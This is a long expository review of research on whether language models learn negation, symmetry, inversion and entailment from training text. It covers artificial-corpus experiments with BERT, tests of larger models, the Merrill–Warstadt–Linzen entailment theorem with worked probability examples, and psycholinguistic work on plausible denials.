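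The lack of other text may matter more. The vocabulary had only 349 tokens and each input had at most 13, so the training data contained no connected passages. Ordinary writing has sentences such as "The soup isn't bad, it's actually quite good", in which one half helps to predict the other and the antonyms appear side by side. It also uses "good" and "bad" in thousands of other contexts that give evidence of how they are related. A model trained on the balanced corpus has to learn the ten pairs of opposites only from the sentences about its 200 subjects.

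These differences make it risky to generalise from the balanced corpus to ordinary pretraining in either direction. The corpus has far more negation than ordinary text and much less of everything else. The result still counts against the idea that making negated sentences more common is enough on its own. Quanta Magazine reported in 2023 that the balanced text had improved BERT's performance in simple cases where an antonym can replace a negation. The published scores support this for the labelling task but not for predicting the missing word.

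### Larger models in 2023

BERT is small by later standards, so larger models might handle negation better. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested autoregressive models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters in *Language models are not naysayers*. They did not train the models on their own corpus, so their results cannot show how much negation training data must contain for a model to handle it well.

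One test by Truong and colleagues has 3,360 negated cloze questions, such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of [blank]", each with a list of wrong answers such as "painkiller" and "drug". The error score measures how much of the probability of the model's top answers falls on listed words. It rose with model size, from 0.083 for a model with 6 billion parameters to 0.172 for GPT-3, and they conclude that larger models are less sensitive to negation. But any word not on the list counts as correct, and a small model that hasn't learned what ibuprofen is will seldom produce "painkiller", so its low error score may partly reflect a lack of knowledge. Comparing these results with those for the same questions without the negation would help to separate the two explanations.

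The error rate rose sharply when the affirmative sentence came first in the prompt, as in "An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of [blank]". The models tended to repeat the last word of the affirmative sentence. Kassner and Schütze had found similar behavior in BERT, which completed "Talk? Birds can [blank]" with "talk".

Truong and colleagues also gave the models 2,000 pairs of words and asked whether each pair were synonyms or antonyms. GPT-3 scored 0.501, where guessing gives 0.5. They cite earlier work in which a version of BERT fine-tuned on labelled pairs reached 92.5%. This looks like the same pattern as the balanced-corpus result, in which models failed after training on prediction but succeeded after training on labels.

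But the models could have learned something about opposites from prediction and still scored 0.501. The 6-billion-parameter model, which also scored at chance on the word pairs, completed "Greed is an antonym of" with "altruism" and "self-sacrifice". It had evidently learned something about which words are opposites but could not use it to answer the word-pair questions. The same might be true of the BERT trained on the balanced corpus, which Kassner and Schütze tested only with fill-in-the-blank sentences.

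InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions, scored 0.687 on the word pairs, and 0.780 when the prompt first defined "synonym" and "antonym". It also did much better than GPT-3 on most questions about whether one negated sentence follows from another. An exception was questions in which negation reverses an entailment, where it scored 0.470, below chance. Truong and colleagues warn that InstructGPT may have improved because its additional training included similar questions.

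In a small trial, ChatGPT did well on difficult examples from the same tests, and Truong and colleagues cautioned that their main findings might not hold for newer models. But Quanta Magazine reported that when Kassner gave ChatGPT the prompt "Alice is not born in Germany. Is Alice born in Hamburg?", it replied that it did not know. In the introduction to the dissertation she submitted in 2024, Kassner wrote that the obvious failures of early models had given way to subtler inconsistencies. The models of 2026 are several generations newer, so these scores can't be used to estimate how often they make such mistakes.

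## Negation, symmetry and inversion as rules to be learned from facts

The balanced corpus tested a single pattern with 200 subjects and ten pairs of antonyms. In 2020, Kassner and colleagues trained BERT from scratch on larger artificial corpora and compared negation with five other rules. The comparison helps show whether "not" is unusually hard to learn or whether the model has difficulty with anything it must infer from its training text.

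### Six rules

Each corpus consists of triples, short facts with a subject, a relation and an object. Kassner and colleagues wrote them in made-up strings, so "Jupiter is big" might appear as "e14 r3 a35". BERT could therefore learn what the strings meant only from the corpus. The vocabulary has 5,000 entities, 500 relations and 1,000 attributes. Half of the relations follow the rule under test, and the other half appear only in random facts.

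Each corpus illustrates one rule. For negation, a program draws an entity and an attribute 16,000 times and each time writes a pair of facts, such as "Jupiter is big" and "Jupiter is not small". One is the premise and the other is the derivable fact. The premise is the negated sentence in about half the pairs. The training text contains all the premises and 90% of the derivable facts. The other 10% are held out for the test.

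At test time, the model is given only "Jupiter is not [blank]", so it must have stored "Jupiter is big" in its weights and learned the rule from other examples. Many studies of reasoning put the premises in the prompt instead. For example, in *Can Pretrained Language Models (Yet) Reason Deductively?*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT and a related model on prompts such as "A bird can fly. A raven is a bird." The models did well on standard examples but gave inconsistent answers when the researchers substituted synonyms, paraphrased the premises or negated the conclusion.

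Some questions have several right answers. If a question has three, for example, its score is the share of the model's top three answers that are right. The precision below is the average score over all questions. The examples are English equivalents of the made-up strings.

| Rule | Premise | Held-out statement | Precision on held-out statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Barack married Michelle | Michelle married Barack | 98.40% |
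| Equivalence | A bird can fly | A bird is able to fly | 98.28% |
| Inversion | John loves soccer | Soccer thrills John | 87.21% |
| Implication | A dog is a mammal | A dog has hair | 80.53% |
| Negation | Jupiter is big | Jupiter is not small | 20.54% |
| Composition | A leopard is faster than a sheep, and a sheep is faster than a snail | A leopard is faster than a snail | 0.01% |

Precision on the training facts was at least 99.95% for every rule, so poor memorization of the premises doesn't explain the model's errors. For the two rules with the worst results, negation and composition, Kassner and colleagues also tried every number of layers below BERT-base's usual twelve. Results for negation were best with four layers, while composition didn't improve with any number.

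Some of the high scores require less inference than others. For equivalence, the model only has to repeat the object of the premise after a different relation. Implication may also be easier than it looks, because each premise implies four facts and the researchers held out individual facts at random. If "a dog has hair" is missing, "a dog has a neocortex" is probably still in the training text, and the model could infer the missing fact from that one without using "a dog is a mammal".

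Composition is the only rule that needs two premises. It became learnable when Kassner and colleagues divided the entities into groups of ten whose members all had the same relations, much as all planes are faster than all cars. Precision then peaked at 76%, but the model could have reached this score without combining premises. If the training text includes the facts that nine planes are faster than bikes and that a tenth belongs to the same group, the model can copy the relation from the nine to the tenth.

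Later work suggests that small corpora contributed to the 0.01% figure. According to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), GPT-2-style autoregressive models can learn to combine facts this way, but the training data they need grows exponentially with task difficulty. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that how the training text presents individual facts also affects whether a learned two-step rule carries over to new facts.

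### Antonyms, and attributes that have none

A precision of 20.54% is poor but well above chance, since a model guessing among 1,000 attributes would be right about 0.1% of the time. So the model had learned some of the antonym pairs, or used them some of the time.

Kassner and colleagues suspected that BERT had too many antonym pairs to learn. When they cut the number of attributes from 1,000 to 125, precision rose to 91%. Under the published settings, each pair has about 29 complete examples in the training text with 1,000 attributes (500 pairs), and about 230 with 125 attributes. The improvement makes it less likely that BERT's failure on the balanced corpus shows that predicting masked words can never teach it such a pattern.

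To test whether a model with 91% precision had learned what "not" means, Kassner and colleagues added another 1,000 attributes that had no antonyms, like "freckled" in the village example. The program assigned them at random in affirmative and negated facts. After training, the researchers inserted or removed "not" in these facts and asked the model to fill in the attribute.

Suppose the training text contains "Eve is freckled" and the question is "Eve is not [blank]". Many answers could be right, because Eve may lack hundreds of attributes, but "freckled" is wrong. The village's co-occurrence learner would answer "freckled" every time. The antonym learner would have to guess and would pick "freckled" less than once in a thousand attempts, while the negation learner would avoid it.

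BERT predicted the same attribute with and without "not" for 38% of these facts, even though it handled the antonym pairs. It would not have done this if it had a general concept of negation, but it easily could have if it had learned antonym negation as a set of word pairs. As with the negated cloze questions, a changed answer in the remaining 62% is not evidence of success.

Kassner and colleagues conclude that BERT can learn antonym negation through co-occurrences but does not understand negation in general. The first half seems right to me as a reading of the numbers, but

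 the second half may describe the corpus as much as the model. "Not" was a made-up string like the others, and in the paired facts its only effect was to swap an attribute for its partner. A model that had learned the swap had learned nearly everything the corpus could teach about it.

The corpus gave a little evidence for a more general rule, because no entity was both big and not big, apart from rare accidents of sampling. But a program assigned the 1,000 unpaired attributes at random, so it would hardly ever have picked the same entity, relation and attribute twice. The unpaired facts would therefore have looked much the same if "not" had meant nothing. A fairer experiment would train the model on data that distinguishes the affirmative and negated forms of some unpaired attributes, such as answered questions like "Is Eve freckled? No", and then test it on other unpaired attributes.

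### Why the symmetry score misled

The model scored 98.40% on symmetry, apparently the clearest success in the table, but it had learned to treat every relation as symmetric. Kassner and colleagues showed this by testing it on the random relations in the same corpus, which were not symmetric. They took a random fact with subject e and object f, put f first, and had the model predict the object. It predicted e in close to 100% of cases, which is like inferring "Ben is Ann's mother" from "Ann is Ben's mother".

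The researchers considered this test unfair to BERT, because the corpus contained no direct evidence that any relation was not symmetric. But it did contain indirect evidence, since about 90% of the facts with symmetric relations appeared in both orders, while those with random relations almost never did. A learner that kept track of this could have told the two kinds of relation apart.

They next added direct evidence, in the form of an equal number of new relations that never held in both directions. They call these anti-symmetric, though mathematicians would say asymmetric. The new facts came in chains like "Ann is a parent of Ben" and "Ben is a parent of Cleo". Ben is the object of the first fact and the subject of the second, but the relation never holds in reverse.

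The model memorised the chains in the training text perfectly. Of the held-out chains, it recognised only 14.85% as non-symmetric and treated the rest as symmetric. The paper does not explain the scoring, but the score presumably counts how often the model avoided naming Ann, because a model could not work out from the corpus who Ben's child is.

Inversion had a similar problem. After training on "soccer thrills John", the model might correctly predict "John loves soccer" but also wrongly predict "soccer loves John" and "John thrills soccer". Kassner and colleagues added facts intended as evidence against these errors, and precision on held-out inverses fell from 87.21% to 17%.

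The 17% result for inversion is harder to interpret than the result for symmetry. In the soccer example, the added facts would include "John loves chess" and "soccer thrills Mary", without their inverses. The question "Soccer thrills [blank]" then has a memorised answer, "Mary", which competes with the held-out answer, "John". The model may have learned that the two relations were inverses and still have ranked "Mary" first. The added facts also made the rule look less reliable, because many facts now lacked an inverse.

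A test of rule learning therefore needs questions on which the model must not make the inference. A model that reverses every relation gets full marks when all are symmetric, but only half marks when half are not. If BERT had kept its 98.40% on symmetric facts after the researchers added the chains, its average over the two kinds would have been about 57%. Tests of other rules need such questions too. A test of implication, for example, should check that the model does not infer "is a mammal" from every property that mammals share with other animals.

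BERT can learn exceptions when the training text states them. In a separate experiment on memorisation, Kassner and colleagues trained a one-layer BERT on groups of entities with shared attributes, such as primates, most of which eat fruit, and on some exceptions. It reproduced all of the shared facts and about 80% of the exceptions. When each exception appeared ten times, it learned them all, but its accuracy on the shared facts fell to about 90%. With symmetry, the model had difficulty applying what it had learned about a relation to facts it had not seen.

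### Opposites and comparisons in ordinary text

Kassner and colleagues also tested pretrained versions of BERT and RoBERTa, a related masked model, on relations in English. The models were consistent on 152 of 154 questions about which countries share borders. But such facts often appear on the web in both orders, so the models may have memorised each order separately.

"Is the opposite of" is a symmetric relation, and 179 of the models' predictions were consistent with that symmetry while 71 were not. But when the researchers changed "opposite" to "same", the models predicted many of the same words. They completed "high is the same as" with "low" and "low is the same as" with "high". They had evidently learned that the words belong together, which is enough to pass a symmetry test but not to understand what an opposite is.

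They did worse when choosing between "smaller" and "larger" for pairs of countries, giving 54 consistent answers and 99 inconsistent ones. For instance, they chose "smaller" both for Brazil compared with Russia and for Russia compared with Brazil. A model that treated "smaller than" as symmetric would answer this way, but so would one that preferred the word "smaller".

Yuan and Vlachos (2025), in *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives*, built a dataset of symmetric and antisymmetric relations. Each item gives a true statement and a version with the subject and object swapped, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. The large version of RoBERTa scored 48.3%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. After further training on as few as 48 examples, it scored 100%.

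That perfect score is weak evidence that the model can work out whether a new relation is symmetric. The dataset has only 14 relations, and the right label depends entirely on the relation, so a model could pass by memorising which of the 14 are symmetric.

### Larger and autoregressive models

Kassner and colleagues acknowledge that each corpus teaches one rule in isolation, with little variation in wording and none of the other clues that ordinary text provides. They also acknowledge that they did not systematically study how model or corpus size affects the results. They suggest that the excessive symmetry might disappear with millions of examples of each relation.

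The 2026 study of relations between entities, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, varied some of these things in autoregressive models trained from scratch. Its corpora describe small sets of people with made-up names, in facts such as "A is the father of B". Under the best conditions, the models correctly answered over 95% of questions about held-out symmetric and inverse facts. Variety of wording, which the 2020 corpora lacked, made a large difference. With 10,000 sets of facts, accuracy on inverse relations between new people rose from 13.5% with one version of each paragraph to 95% with ten.

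When the number of sets reached 200,000, accuracy on held-out facts fell below 5%, although the models could still apply the rules to new people described in the prompt. They probably lacked the capacity to memorise so many names. A model can therefore learn a rule but fail on a held-out statement because it has not retained the premise. This is why it matters that BERT reproduced nearly all its training facts in 2020.

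The 2026 study did not test anti-symmetric relations, so it can't show whether its models also reversed relations that don't hold in reverse. After training on "A is the father of B", a model could answer "Who is the son of A?" correctly by naming B in reply to any family question about A. Asking "Who is the father of A?" would expose this. The questions about new people have a similar weakness, which the paper acknowledges, because a prompt with only a few names may let the model find the answer by simple matching.

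Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, trained autoregressive models of many sizes from scratch on facts generated by chains of rules. Larger models needed no less data complexity to reason about, and given enough training

Smaller models could match the accuracy of larger ones on held-out facts. With very long training, the larger models sometimes did worse because they overfitted. Size alone is therefore unlikely to fix the 2020 failures. But each question offered the right answer alongside nine randomly chosen wrong ones, so a model would seldom have lost marks for making tempting but invalid inferences.

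Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested for invalid reversals and found none. They trained a masked model and an autoregressive one with an added masking step, both from scratch, on 20 relations and their inverses. The models got at least 99.5% of the held-out inverses right. When the researchers kept the original relation but swapped the entities, the models never gave the answer that would be right only if the relation were symmetric.

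This seems to contradict the 2020 result, but the corpus was different. It had 1,000 entities and 20,000 facts before reversal, which suggests that every entity was the subject of one fact for each relation. If so, the model had memorised a separate answer to the swapped question, and BERT had also been perfect on memorised chains. A second test used nonsense words in English sentences. Pretrained models that were then trained on "femp are more dangerous than glon" never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". Memorised answers are a less likely explanation here, but the models may have learned from earlier English text that "more dangerous than" holds in only one direction.

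BERT's tendency to reverse facts also seems to conflict with the reversal curse, in which autoregressive models trained on "A is B" often fail to produce "B is A".

Implication poses a similar problem. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. The facts gave a home city and a language for some people but only a city for others, whose language the models had to infer. All five did this almost perfectly. They also learned arbitrary links, such as between the country where someone lives and the programming language they use. The right answer ranked better than chance among the five options in 17 of 20 combinations of model and arbitrary link.

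If everyone in the training text who lives in France codes in Java, it is reasonable to expect the next person in France to do so too. Huang and colleagues call this second kind of inference hallucination, but the models were wrong only about the outside world, which the training text did not reflect. As with symmetry, the result depends on whether the corpus contains counterexamples, and this one had none.

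None of these later experiments included negation among the rules, so they did not test whether a larger autoregressive model trained from scratch would learn more than antonym pairs and apply "not" correctly to attributes without an opposite.

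## Recovering entailment from the probabilities of sentences

The experiments so far mostly used artificial corpora of separate facts. But people write ordinary text for others to read, and they mostly avoid contradicting themselves or telling readers what they already know. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) prove that, under some simplifying assumptions about speakers, these habits would let anyone who knew the exact probability of every text work out which sentences entail which.

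### The dispute over meaning and form

The proof is part of an old dispute. In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris argued that patterns of which sentences occur together could be the data for a theory of meaning. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller took the opposite view in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. A language model's training text contains only the expressions, which they call form, so they conclude that a model can't learn meaning from form alone, however well it imitates people who know the meaning.

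They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an underwater cable that two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, use to send each other messages. The octopus learns the patterns well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. Then a bear attacks the other speaker, who asks for advice on defending herself with some sticks. The octopus knows which words tend to go with "bear" and "stick" but has never connected those words with actual bears or sticks, so it can't give useful advice.

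A speaker's intentions influence the text even though they don't appear in it. Someone who writes "Ann bought a red bicycle" is unlikely to continue with "Ann did not buy a bicycle", which contradicts it, or with "Ann bought a bicycle", which adds nothing. "It was second-hand" is much more likely. All three continuations are about the same subject, so a model needs more than the topic to predict which one comes next. Representing which sentences contradict or repeat each other, which depends on what they mean, would help the model do this.

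Whether this answers Bender and Koller depends on what counts as understanding. Some philosophers hold that knowing what a sentence means is knowing what follows from it, in which case a model that got every entailment right would understand the language. Bender and Koller require more, since a learner could work out that one made-up string entails another without knowing that both are about Jupiter. Experiments with negated statements test only whether a model learns what sentences imply, so they don't depend on which view of understanding is right.

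### Truthful speakers

In the theory, a world is a complete way things might be. Each speaker believes that one particular world is the real one and describes it. A sentence is true in some worlds and false in others, and x entails y if y is true in every world in which x is true. A uniformly truthful speaker chooses each sentence at random, with equal probability, from those that are true in the speaker's world.

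Let p(xy) be the probability that a text starts with sentence x followed by sentence y, averaged over all speakers. For uniformly truthful speakers:

x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx)

To see why, let n(w) be the number of sentences that are true in world w. If x and y are both true there, a speaker produces "x, y" with probability 1/n(w)², and "x, x" with the same probability. If x is true and y is false, the speaker can still produce "x, x" but never "x, y". So the difference between the two averages comes only from worlds of the second kind:

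p(xx) − p(xy) = the sum of p(w)/n(w)² over all worlds w in which x is true and y is false

Every term in the sum is positive, so the difference is zero only if there are no such worlds, which is what entailment means.

Suppose a film is good, middling or bad, with equal probability, and that speakers have only the sentences "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad". Two of these are true in each world, such as "not good" and "not bad" for a middling film. Ignoring how a text ends, a speaker produces each of the four ordered pairs of true sentences, including repeats, with probability 1/4. Each world where both sentences in a pair are true therefore contributes 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 to the probability of that pair.

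| First sentence | then "good" | then "bad" | then "not good" | then "not bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1/12 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| "bad" | 0 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 |
| "not good" | 0 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| "not bad" | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/6 |

The pair "good, not bad" has the same probability as "good, good", so "good" entails "not bad". But "not bad" does not entail "good", since "not bad, good" has probability 1/12 and "not bad, not bad" has 1/6. The second pair is more probable because speakers who think the film is middling also produce it.

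The antonym learner from the village would get this wrong because it treats "not bad" and "good" as interchangeable. The phrase "not good, not bad" could correct it, but only someone describing a middling film would write that.

The speakers' beliefs don't have to be correct. A person who is wrong about a film still won't call it both good and bad, so the test can recover what the sentences imply without determining which of them are true. But it can't distinguish an entailment from a belief that everyone shares. If no speaker believes that any guide is short, "Ada is a guide" will appear to entail "Ada is tall".

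The theorem's result depends on the assumption that speakers mean what they write, though, as well as on the text. Suppose a script replaces every sentence in the film texts with its negation, as in the two-model design. According to the test, "not bad" would then entail "good", but "good" would not entail "not bad", which is the reverse of the correct result. Because of the duality discussed earlier, this error can't be detected from the altered text.

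### Gricean speakers

Real people don't pick true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore also consider what they call Gricean speakers, after H. P. Grice, who held that speakers try to be informative without saying more than they need to. A Gricean speaker weighs how much a sentence would tell the listener against the cost of producing it, which is higher for long or complicated sentences. After saying x in world w, the speaker continues with y with a probability proportional to

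exp(α × I(y | x, w) − c(y))

Here I(y | x, w) is the information that y adds for a listener who has already heard x, c(y) is the cost of y, and α determines how much weight the speaker gives to information. A sentence that x entails adds no information. A false sentence has negative information, since it would lead the listener away from the truth.

This rule often puts negated sentences at a disadvantage. "Good" leaves one of the three worlds open, while "not bad" leaves two. Suppose the listener takes sentences literally and starts with no opinion, both sentences have the same cost, and α is 5. A speaker who thinks the film is good is then 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to open with "good" as with "not bad".

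The simple test no longer works for such speakers, because p(xy) and p(xx) may differ just because one sentence costs more than the other. The revised test removes the cost by comparing each sentence with stopping. If `$` marks the end of the text, then:

x entails y if and only if `p(xy)/p(x$) = p(yy)/p(y$)`

The right-hand side compares how likely people are to repeat y with how likely they are to stop after saying it once. Repeating y gives the listener no new information, so the ratio depends only on the cost of y. If x entails y, saying y after x gives no new information either, so the two sides are equal. For example, if the cost of "Ann bought a bicycle" is one unit higher than the cost of stopping, a speaker who has just said it is about 0.37 (e⁻¹) times as likely to repeat it as to stop. The ratio is the same after "Ann bought a red bicycle". After "Ann went into town", the purchase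 would be new information, and the ratio would usually be higher.

The "only if" part was too strong. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which applies the test to real models, reports an erratum to the earlier paper. The two sides can also be equal when x almost rules out y. In that case, y is false in most of the worlds that x leaves open but very informative in the few where it is true, and these two effects can cancel out. This is a problem if the test is used on negated sentences, because it can mistake a near contradiction for an entailment.

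The 2022 paper also proves a more general result for speakers who are neither uniformly truthful nor Gricean. Suppose that whenever two interpretations of the sentences disagree about what entails what, they also give some text different probabilities. Then the probabilities of texts determine the entailments. But the proof gives no formula for finding the entailments, and they may be impractical or even impossible to compute.

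### How much text the test needs

The theorems are about exact probabilities, but in practice researchers have to estimate them. The most direct method is to count how often each text occurs in a corpus. Merrill and colleagues estimated that, for Gricean speakers, testing entailment between four-word sentences this way would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, which they compare to the amount of text GPT-3 was trained on. Testing ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷ sentences, or ten million times as many.

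The amount of text required grows quickly because longer sentences are rarer. Under their assumptions, each extra word multiplies it by 21. These amounts are enough to guarantee a certain precision, so less text might do in practice. But even with that guarantee, the comparison between the two ratios could be wrong by a factor of about 2.7, which is more than the factor of two between "not bad, good" and "not bad, not bad" in the film example.

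A language model can do better than counting because it assigns a probability even to sentences it has never seen. But p(yy), the probability of the same sentence twice in a row, is hard to estimate. People seldom repeat a sentence this way, so a model can estimate p(yy) badly and still predict ordinary text very well, which means training does little to correct the error. Merrill and colleagues doubted in 2022 that standard training would produce usable estimates without an infeasible amount of data.

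The test did work in a very small artificial language. The language has three possible worlds and seven utterances, one for each non-empty set of worlds, and the utterance that is true in all three worlds ends the text. The film sentences would be four of these utterances, and the other three would be "middling", "not middling" and the end mark. A program generated up to 10 million texts by simulating Gricean speakers. One model counted whole texts, and the other, a trigram model, estimated the probability of each utterance from the two before it.

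Across about 1.1 million pairs of texts, the two sides of the test were closer to equal, on average, when the first text entailed the second. The trigram model needed less training data than counting did. So even a very simple model can pick up some information about entailment from unlabeled text, provided the speakers follow the theory exactly.

But the models treated each utterance as a single symbol, so "not bad" had no part in common with "bad". They could learn about "not bad" only from the utterances that appeared with it. They didn't have to learn what "not" does, and the experiment couldn't have shown whether they would apply "not" correctly to an adjective they had only seen without it.

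### The reversed result in real models

In 2024, Merrill and colleagues applied the test to language models trained on human text. They used the smallest and largest public versions of GPT-2, OPT, Llama 1, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, which range from about 117 million to 70 billion parameters. The test sentences came from four existing collections, RTE, MNLI, WaNLI and ANLI. Each item is a pair of passages labeled by whether the first entails the second. The researchers calculated the four probabilities in the test without asking the models about entailment, then combined the logarithms into a score that should be about zero for entailed pairs and higher for the rest.

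To measure how well the score separated the two kinds of pair, they calculated how often a random pair of one kind outscored a random pair of the other, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The separation was imperfect but well above chance across the four collections, and better than that of a baseline using only sentence lengths. But entailed pairs had higher scores, the opposite of what the theory predicted. This means that the models assigned a higher probability to a sentence when the text before it already entailed it.

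Models that predicted text better showed a stronger reversed effect on all four collections. Merrill and colleagues also tested Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model, at different points in its training. The effect grew throughout training and rose sharply on three of the collections at around a billion tokens. They repeated the analysis without the contradictory pairs, which would be expected to have low probabilities anyway, and got broadly similar results.

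They conclude that the models represent some aspects of meaning in order to predict text. The reversal makes this harder to establish. The original theory predicts that people avoid sentences closely related to what they have just said if those sentences add nothing. A model that only associates words would be unlikely to reproduce that pattern, but it could easily produce the reverse. A paragraph about a flood makes another sentence about the same flood more likely, and an entailed sentence probably shares more words with the text before it than an unrelated one does. The length baseline doesn't rule out this explanation.

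The researchers also generated five sets of simpler sentences, in which the entailed continuation and the other one use nearly the same words:

| Set | First sentence | Entailed | Not entailed | Direction that worked better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectives | I saw James | I saw James or Olivia | I saw James and Olivia | Original |
| Numbers | At least two of the crops failed | At least one of the crops failed | At least three of the crops failed | Mostly original |
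| Quantifiers | All of the crops failed | Some of the crops failed | None of the crops failed | Reversed |
| Passives | Olivia saw Mia | Mia was seen | Olivia was seen | Reversed |
| Datives | Liam baked Noah a cake | Liam baked a cake | Liam baked Noah | Reversed |

The connectives are probably the best evidence for the original theory. Someone who has just said that she saw James has no reason to add that she saw James or Olivia, but she might add that she saw James and Olivia. The models gave the "or" continuation a lower probability, even though the two differ by only one word. The examples with numbers mostly followed the same pattern.

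Two of the reversed results have simpler explanations. "None of the crops failed" contradicts the first sentence, so a model only has to avoid contradictions to prefer "some". "Liam baked Noah" is a very odd thing to say about anybody, and the test may not fully correct for that. The passives are more of a problem for the theory, since "Olivia was seen" is a normal sentence, does not contradict "Olivia saw Mia", and would give the reader new information.

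None of the five sets tests "not" directly, and Hossain and colleagues found that negation is rare in the sort of collection that the other items came from. So the results provide little evidence about whether a model trained on ordinary text learns that "good" entails "not bad".

### Why people repeat themselves

Merrill and colleagues suspected that the reversal came from the assumption that speakers avoid redundancy. They looked for redundant sentences in books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers by taking six consecutive sentences and checking whether the first five entailed the sixth. They counted the sixth as redundant only if two automatic classifiers and a manual check all agreed. The proportion counted as redundant ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in one collection of news articles.

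A Gricean writer would add redundant sentences far less often. Suppose the writer always has an alternative of the same length that would give the reader about 14 bits of information. Merrill and colleagues calculate that the writer should then choose the redundant sentence at most once in about 22,000 times. The observed rates are roughly 50 to 400 times higher, and they are probably underestimates because the check was so strict.

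About 44% of the redundant sentences were repetitions, and 36% were summaries or conclusions. One reviewer complained that his beer came with a lemon in it, then added that it was a lemon and not an orange. A Gricean speaker would almost never add this, because anyone who knows that the fruit is a lemon knows that it isn't an orange. Evidently, people do sometimes write an affirmative sentence next to a negated one that is consistent with it.

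The reversal may occur because people repeat things in case the reader missed them. If so, it should disappear when the first sentence appears several times in the prompt. Merrill and colleagues tried five copies, but the effect was still reversed, and the reversed test worked slightly better than before. Adding blank spaces instead of copies helped almost as much, so they attribute the improvement to the extra computation a model can do on a longer input.

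They think explanations are a more promising answer. A conclusion is easier to follow after the reasons for it, but the original theory doesn't account for this because it gives a sentence the same cost wherever it appears. Suppose the cost of y falls when x prepares the reader for it. The new score is the original score, plus the amount x lowers the cost of y, minus the amount y lowers its own cost when repeated. If x lowers the cost of y enough, entailed sentences can score higher than others, as they did in the models.

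If this account is right, unrelated material should weaken the effect. The researchers tested this with texts such as "Olivia lives in Paris. James lives in Tokyo. Olivia lives in France." Adding more sentences like the one about James lowered the score in all models with at least 65 billion parameters, but the results for smaller models were inconsistent. Merrill and colleagues consider this weak evidence. A model that relied on association might behave the same way, because the extra sentences would also dilute the link between "Paris" and "France".

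The account also doesn't specify how much one sentence should reduce the cost of another, so it can't predict which sets of sentences will follow the original test. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the connectives followed it because "James or Olivia" introduces a person the first sentence hasn't mentioned, so nothing has prepared the reader for her. They also acknowledge that the reversal might come from errors in the models' probabilities rather than from how people write.

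### Telling "and" from "or"

Entailment between whole sentences depends on small words such as "and", "or" and "not". In *AND does not mean OR*, Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021) trained language models on formal languages, including propositional logic, in which each symbol has an exact meaning. They generated the training text under various constraints and checked whether the models came to represent the symbols for these three words differently. None of the corpora produced a model that clearly distinguished symbols with different meanings, such as AND and OR.

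Duality doesn't explain this failure, because a learner can tell the symbols for "and" and "or" apart without knowing which one means "and". In a text by truthful speakers, for instance, "not A" can follow "A or B" but never "A and B".

How easily a model can find such evidence depends on how researchers arrange the training text. A single short formula contains very little of it, since "A and B" and "A or B" are both well formed and can both be true. The difference appears when several statements about the same situation occur together, so that one restricts what can come next. In Kassner and Schütze's balanced corpus, "Ada is good" and "Ada is not bad" were separate inputs, so BERT could connect them only through the name. Merrill and colleagues' theory suggests varying that experiment so that each input contains several sentences about the same person, while the held-out statements stay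 the same.

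## What denials convey and whether models pick it up

Newspaper readers who see "the minister did not resign" will assume that her resignation had been in question. The sentence does not entail this, but people mostly deny what somebody believes or might well believe. A script that negates every sentence in a corpus does so whether or not anyone would believe the original, so it changes what the sentences suggest as well as whether they are true.

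### When a denial sounds natural

The psychologist Peter Wason tested the habit in *The contexts of plausible denial* (1965). His participants saw eight items at a time, seven alike and one different, such as seven red circles and a blue one. One group described them as an exception and the rest ("Circle 4 is blue and the others are red"). The other described them as a smaller and a larger class ("One circle is blue and seven are red"). Wason then timed both groups as they completed a sentence about the items. The first group completed negated sentences faster when the sentences denied that the exception was like the rest, as in "Circle 4 is not red". The second group showed no such advantage.

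Both groups saw the same items, so the colours alone cannot explain the difference. Wason suspected the difference depended on how people had coded the colour in their descriptions. Someone who has just thought of red as the normal colour might expect circle 4 to be red, and the denial corrects that expectation. Later experiments by other psychologists also found that people process a negated sentence faster when they can take it as a correction. For example, "I didn't drive to work" is a natural remark from someone who usually drives.

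Not every negated sentence is a denial of this kind. For example, "There's no milk" may just tell someone that the milk has run out. Laverghetta and Licato note that children first use negation to reject things, then to say that something is missing, and only later to deny that a claim is true.

### What a negated newspaper would teach

Suppose a newspaper covers 1,000 ministers, 100 of whom face calls to resign. Of those 100, 40 resign and 60 refuse. The newspaper reports the calls, the resignations and the refusals. The other 900 ministers do not resign, and the newspaper never mentions resignation in connection with them.

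Before reading anything about a particular minister, a reader should put the chance that she faced calls to resign at 10%. Taken literally, "she did not resign" rules out only the 40 who resigned. Of the remaining 960 ministers, 60 faced calls, so the chance falls to 6.25%. But the newspaper prints the sentence only about those 60, so for a reader who knows this, the chance instead rises to 100%.

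A script could produce two different negated texts from the same events. It could list every true denial, as in the consistent-pair design, or negate the newspaper sentence by sentence, so that "the opposition called on her to go" becomes "the opposition did not call on her to go".

| Training text | Ministers who "did not resign" | Calls for them to go, according to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 60 | In every case |
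| List of all true denials | 960 | In 60 cases (6.25%) |
| Negated newspaper | 40 | In no case |

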